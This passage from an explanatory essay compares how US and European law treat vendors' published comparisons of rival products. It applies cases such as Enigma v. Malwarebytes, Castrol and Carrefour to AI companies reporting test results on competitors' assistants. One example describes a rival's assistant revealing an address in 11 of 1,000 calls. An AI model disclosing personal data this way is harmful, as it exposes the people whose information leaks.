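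Courts in most European countries make the loser pay much of the winner's legal costs, while American companies normally pay their own lawyers even when they win. California lets people sued over their public statements ask for early dismissal, but this protection excludes most statements a business makes about a competitor's products. A small vendor that publishes a true but unwelcome test result therefore probably faces a greater financial risk in the United States than in most of Europe, even though American law as written is more permissive of comparisons.

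Some critics think the Enigma ruling has made this worse for security companies. One is the law professor Eric Goldman, who helped to file a brief supporting an earlier Malwarebytes appeal and wrote *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*. He has a point, because security products exist to warn people about bad software, and some of that software belongs to competitors. If each warning may lead to years of litigation, a cautious company will issue fewer of them, and users will install programs they should have avoided.

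But Malwarebytes also stood to gain if users removed Enigma's programs, and a user who reads "threat" has no practical way to check it. Under the ruling, the company could still lawfully warn people by using the milder label. AI vendors can similarly report what they observed instead of giving a verdict. "Alder's assistant revealed an address in 11 of 1,000 calls" is legally safer than "unsafe" and tells a bank more.

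The threat of a lawsuit works best against specific, checkable falsehoods. A competitor can still choose which rows to include in its comparison, within the limits on misleading selections, and no rule requires it to mention a weakness that both products share. Neither system gives the bank much protection against claims a salesperson makes in a private meeting, because Alder will rarely find out about them.

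The law is also limited by how slowly courts work. Castrol sued on 19 December 1991 and won its temporary ban on 20 March 1992, which is quick for a court. The CJEU answered the Austrian court's questions about Hartlauer's 1997 leaflets in 2003, and it ruled in 2017 on a campaign Carrefour began in 2012. An AI company may replace its model several times even in the three months Castrol waited. By the time a court decided that Birch's table was wrong about Alder's assistant, the bank would have signed its contract and both companies would be selling different products.
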